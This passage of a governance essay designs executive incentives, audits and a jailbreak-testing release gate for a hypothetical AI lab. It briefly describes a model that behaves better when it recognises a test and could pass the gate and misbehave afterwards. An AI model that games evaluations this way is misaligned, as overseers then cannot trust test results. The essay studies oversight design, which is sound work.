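| Hired attackers can't copy a decoy file kept with the model's weights in six weeks of trying | 30 September | Security firm the committee picks | $1 million per executive; committee publishes the result | Tighten security only during the test | Attack starts unannounced |
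| At least 40 people and 3% of research computing power go to long-horizon safety research | End of each quarter | Auditor, from payroll and usage logs | Larkfield makes up any shortfall next quarter; committee publishes the figures | Relabel product work | Panel of outside researchers can strike projects from the count |
| Release gate: no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of expert attack, with at most 1% of harmless requests refused | Before each major release | Outside testers; committee decides | Model waits | Repeat the test until the model passes | Committee sees every attempt |
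| Release the new model to customers | 1 October | Committee | $1 million per executive, less 1% for each day late | Launch an unfinished model | No payment unless the gate has opened |

The report's deadline depends on the release because a fixed date would let Larkfield launch first and read the report later. Tying the two together also lets evaluators take longer when they need to. Anthropic (2026) recounts that in 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and said the delay had made them better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. At Larkfield, the same delay would move the launch back three days.

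The plan includes repair time because failures are frequent enough to give a useful average and executives can assign more engineers to fix them. Its security target is based on an attack instead of a checklist because an attacker may be able to get in through the items left unfinished. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it also notes that security depends on the weakest link.

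The research minimum applies every quarter because OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power had no interim amounts. The plan includes the release gate because it takes effect before harm occurs and affects even a founder who would barely notice a bonus. Larkfield's leaders would have a launch date anyway, so the plan includes it to show the board what the leaders lose if they delay a launch for safety.

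The committee chooses the checkers because auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when the factories didn't choose them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained a similar power in April 2026, when it became able to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports.

### Which targets carry pay

Executives earn bonuses for meeting the repair and security targets because people already know how to do most of this work, and Manso's theory suggests that one-year contracts do little harm to work of that kind. They earn no bonus for the risk report, because a bonus for delivering it would reward even a thin report, and a bonus for a favorable one would give them a reason to pressure the evaluators. The gate needs no separate bonus because the launch bonus shrinks while the launch is delayed.

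No bonus depends on the results of long-horizon research, because nobody can judge them within a year and such a bonus would lead executives to favor methods that already work. The auditor therefore checks only the spending, and the panel assesses the research in writing, without a score that affects anyone's pay.

The panel should have several members. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) point out that someone judged by a single evaluator can focus on whatever that evaluator likes. This is harder with several evaluators whose biases differ, which is one reason universities use committees for tenure decisions.

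Executives can earn twice as much from the safety targets as from the launch, but they still have a financial reason to launch. Suppose each already owns $200 million of Larkfield stock. If a delay cut the share price by 1 percent, each would lose $2 million, as much as all the safety bonuses combined. The plan therefore has to rely mainly on the gate to stop an unsafe release.

### A leader who neglects safety

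Suppose Larkfield's founder has assigned only 15 people to long-horizon safety research, and serious failures stay open for 70 days on average. The founder has to act on the research minimum first, and in January moves 25 more people into this research, choosing those the product teams need least. The executives miss the first repair target and lose $250,000 each, so they move engineers from new features to repairs. By summer, serious failures stay open for an average of 29 days.

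In early September the testers find a universal jailbreak after 300 hours, so Larkfield cannot release the model yet. It fixes the safeguards, repeats the test and releases the model five weeks late, which costs each executive $350,000 of the launch bonus.

By December the model is safer, and Larkfield has only just met the minimums for research staff, computing power and repair time. A single result like this is weak evidence of neglect, because a conscientious leader may also think that 40 researchers are enough. But suppose a neglectful leader lands just above a given minimum 80 percent of the time, and a conscientious one 30 percent. If the board initially thought the two equally likely, three such results would make it about 95 percent confident that the leader is neglectful. The true figure would be lower because the results aren't fully independent.

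The board learns much less about work that the targets don't cover. For example, the founder may have cut the team that looks for new kinds of failure to speed up repairs. The panel's report might show that the 25 new researchers have little to do, but only if the panel talks to them.

### A conscientious leader

Now suppose the founder already has 70 people on long-horizon research with 5 percent of research computing power, and failures stay open for 25 days. The research minimum changes nothing. The outside tests take some staff time, but the founder would have wanted most of them anyway.

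In July, researchers notice signs that the new model behaves better when it recognizes a test. The founder wants to move 20 engineers from repairs to investigating this, which would raise the average repair time to 36 days and cost each executive $250,000. The repair target therefore gives executives a financial reason to keep the engineers on repairs when they should be investigating.

The founder asks the committee to excuse the missed target. The committee consults the panel, agrees and publishes its reasons. Baker and colleagues analyze a similar arrangement, in which an employer measures performance objectively but decides afterwards how much weight to give the measure. The employer can then correct for a measure that rewards the wrong thing, provided employees trust the employer to be fair.

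By the end of the year, the board knows that the founder has spent far more than the minimum on research and has reported a problem that none of the targets would have exposed. The founder's request is better evidence than the spending, which could also be a way to impress the board. But a committee that didn't understand the request might have refused it, and the founder might not have asked again.

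### A leader who games the targets

A dishonest founder at Larkfield starts with 22 people in long-horizon research and relabels 20 product researchers to bring the total to 42. The panel reads the project descriptions of those 20 and removes 18 people from the count, which leaves 24. Larkfield has to admit that it is 16 short of its target of 40.

False repairs are harder to detect. Suppose engineers at a dishonest company mark 100 failures as fixed each quarter, but 30 of the fixes block only the example that the testers reported. An honest company might have five bad fixes in 100. Each quarter, the testers retest ten fixes chosen at random, and the committee investigates if at least three fail. The chance of an investigation in any quarter is about 63 percent for the dishonest company and less than 1 percent for the honest one. Over four quarters, the chance of at least one investigation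 is about 98 percent for the dishonest company and 3 percent for the honest one.

In August the founder tries to get around the gate by offering the model to 200 customers as a "research preview". The preview has to wait like any other launch, provided the committee has defined a major release as giving a new model to anyone outside the company except its testers.

By December the board knows that it can't trust Larkfield's own figures, but it still doesn't know how many tricks it missed. It can cancel the stock of any executives who took part in falsifying results, and dismiss the founder if they agreed beforehand that falsification counts as cause.

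### A rival releases first

Suppose the founder is honest and reasonably careful, and a rival releases a stronger model on 1 September. Larkfield's testers have completed 400 of their 1,000 hours. Customers begin to leave, and the founder asks the committee to open the gate early, arguing that Larkfield's model would add little danger because the rival's is already available.

The committee can't easily check this argument. Williams and Freund warn that a company with an exception for competitors has an incentive to claim that its model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot. Larkfield's committee therefore refuses to shorten the test but pays to increase the number of testers from 10 to 20. At 30 hours a week each, they could complete the remaining 600 hours in one week instead of two. At $300 an hour, the whole test costs $300,000, which is very little compared with the revenue from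 a major model.

On 5 September the testers find a universal jailbreak. Repairs take four weeks, repeating the test takes 12 days, and the committee then has two weeks to read the report. The company releases the model on 29 October, 28 days late, and each executive loses $280,000. A 28-day delay is long for this industry. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

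The gate applies all year, and the launch target makes the executives want to open it. By the end of the year, the board knows whether the founder will accept an expensive delay, which it couldn't have learned if no such delay had been needed. It doesn't know whether the public was much safer, because people could use the rival's model the whole time.

### Where the plan fails

A founder who controls the votes could replace the three directors in September and open the gate.

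A model that recognizes tests could pass the gate and behave badly afterwards. The conscientious founder's researchers noticed this problem, but they weren't responding to a target. A model can also do harm inside the company before Larkfield releases it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Larkfield could add a similar wait, but it would need to decide what to check during that time.

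The committee may also have too much to do. If Larkfield released a major model every month, the two-week reading periods alone would take up 24 weeks a year. The directors would be tempted to approve reports without reading them closely, and the founder would be tempted to describe each new model as a minor update.

### Board judgment without numerical targets

A board could instead set no numerical targets and judge its leaders' safety work as a whole at the end of the year, after reading evaluations and talking to researchers. A conscientious founder could then move 20 engineers to a more important problem without asking anyone to excuse a missed target. This approach also gives a dishonest founder no fixed formula to exploit.

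Many companies already rely partly on judgment to set pay. Baker and colleagues describe Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment manufacturer, where about half of a typical worker's pay depended on how many items they made. The rest was a bonus based on a supervisor's opinion of qualities such as dependability and cooperation.

A court can't enforce a promise to reward good judgment about safety, because nobody can prove whether a leader showed it. Leaders will believe the promise only if the company would lose more by breaking it than it would save. In Baker and colleagues' model, a company that breaks such a promise loses its employees' trust for good, so the largest believable bonus is:

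(yearly profit with trust − yearly profit without trust) / r

Here r is the company's discount rate. If trust is worth $3 million a year to Larkfield and r is 10 percent, the board can credibly promise up to $30 million. If the relationship also has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the effective rate rises to about 22 percent and the limit falls to $13.5 million. Judgment therefore works less well at a company whose board or owners may soon change.

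Good numerical measures can make these promises less believable. If Larkfield could do nearly as well with a formula alone, it would lose little by breaking its word. But measures too poor to use alone can make the promises more believable, because they make the relationship more valuable and so give the company more to lose. Safety measures seem more likely to be too poor to use alone, which is an argument for combining a few targets with the board's judgment.

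The directors' judgment also depends on how much they can see. Baker and colleagues discuss a composite law firm whose founders knew the partners' work well enough to divide the profits themselves. As the firm grew, a committee took over, and partners doubted that it knew enough to be fair. The firm began to use figures such as billable hours, but the committee didn't give them fixed weights because it didn't want partners to chase the formula. Directors who meet a few times a year know less about an AI lab than those founders knew about their firm, but embedded evaluators could help them learn more.

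The model is mainly about employers who are too stingy, whereas a lab's directors may be too generous, as Transocean's were. Lang (2023) stresses that pay under such a contract depends on the reported evaluation, not on actual performance, so the contract must remove any reason to misreport. Larkfield could promise to give every bonus it withholds to an unrelated charity, so that it would save nothing by judging its leaders unfairly. The promise wouldn't stop directors from being lenient with a founder they like, and a neglectful founder might benefit most from their leniency.

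### Minimum staffing and investment

Another option is to promise minimum staffing or investment, as Williams and Freund suggest for Anthropic's safety goals. Larkfield's whole plan might be a promise to keep 150 people and 8 percent of research computing power on safety for two years. An auditor could check this from payroll and usage logs without anyone having to agree on what counts as a serious failure.

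A promise to keep a minimum number of staff on safety would have been useful at Anthropic in November, when the company moved extra people to safety projects. It would make it harder to move them back once training starts in January. The promise also leaves researchers free to choose their problems, so it is less likely than a bonus to steer them toward quick results.

A fixed number of safety staff can quickly become too small. If Larkfield grew from 2,000 to 4,000 employees, its 150 safety staff would fall from 7.5 to 3.75 percent of the company. A percentage target avoids this, but it could require the company to hire faster than it can find good researchers. Larkfield could promise whichever of the two is larger, with a year to catch up after rapid growth.

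A minimum would do about as much for long-horizon research under the neglectful founder as the full plan, and it wouldn't hinder the conscientious founder. The dishonest founder could still relabel staff unless someone reviewed the staff's work. A minimum also wouldn't stop an early release after a rival's launch. Williams and Freund's other suggestion, that the board approve any model above a certain level of capability, would help prevent that. Together, the two promises would be much simpler than Larkfield's plan and may be the better choice for a board with little time or expertise.

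### Trying the plan before pay depends on it

The board could measure repair time and security for a year before tying pay to them. It would learn how much the results vary by chance and whether the testers agree on what counts as serious. It could also check whether the results match what the panel and the safety staff know about the company.

Executives who expect their pay to depend on repair time next year have a reason to work slowly this year to get an easier target. Lincoln Electric had a similar problem because it paid workers per item, and they might hold back if they expected the company to cut the rate once they worked faster. It promised to change rates only after important technological innovations. Larkfield's board could set the 30-day target before the trial begins and adopt a similar rule for changing it.

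When bonuses begin, the board could try them on some engineering teams first. Suppose Larkfield has 20 teams and offers ten of them, chosen at random, a bonus for fast repairs. If teams' average repair times typically differ by about ten days, a gap of less than about nine days between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The test would therefore detect only a large effect, but if the board saw no difference, it would have some reason to doubt that the bonus was worth paying.

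The board should also track some safety work that earns no bonus, such as repairs of less serious failures. If those repairs slow down while the rewarded ones speed up, the lab is probably shifting engineers between safety tasks instead of doing more safety work. A rise in resignations among long-horizon researchers would be another warning.

Larkfield would benefit from agreeing in advance on what would make its board drop a target. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". He pushed for about a year before the policy changed. Larkfield's board could review each target every six months and publish the reasons for any change. The release gate and the research minimum should start immediately, since no bonus depends on them and a year's delay would leave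 several models without either protection.
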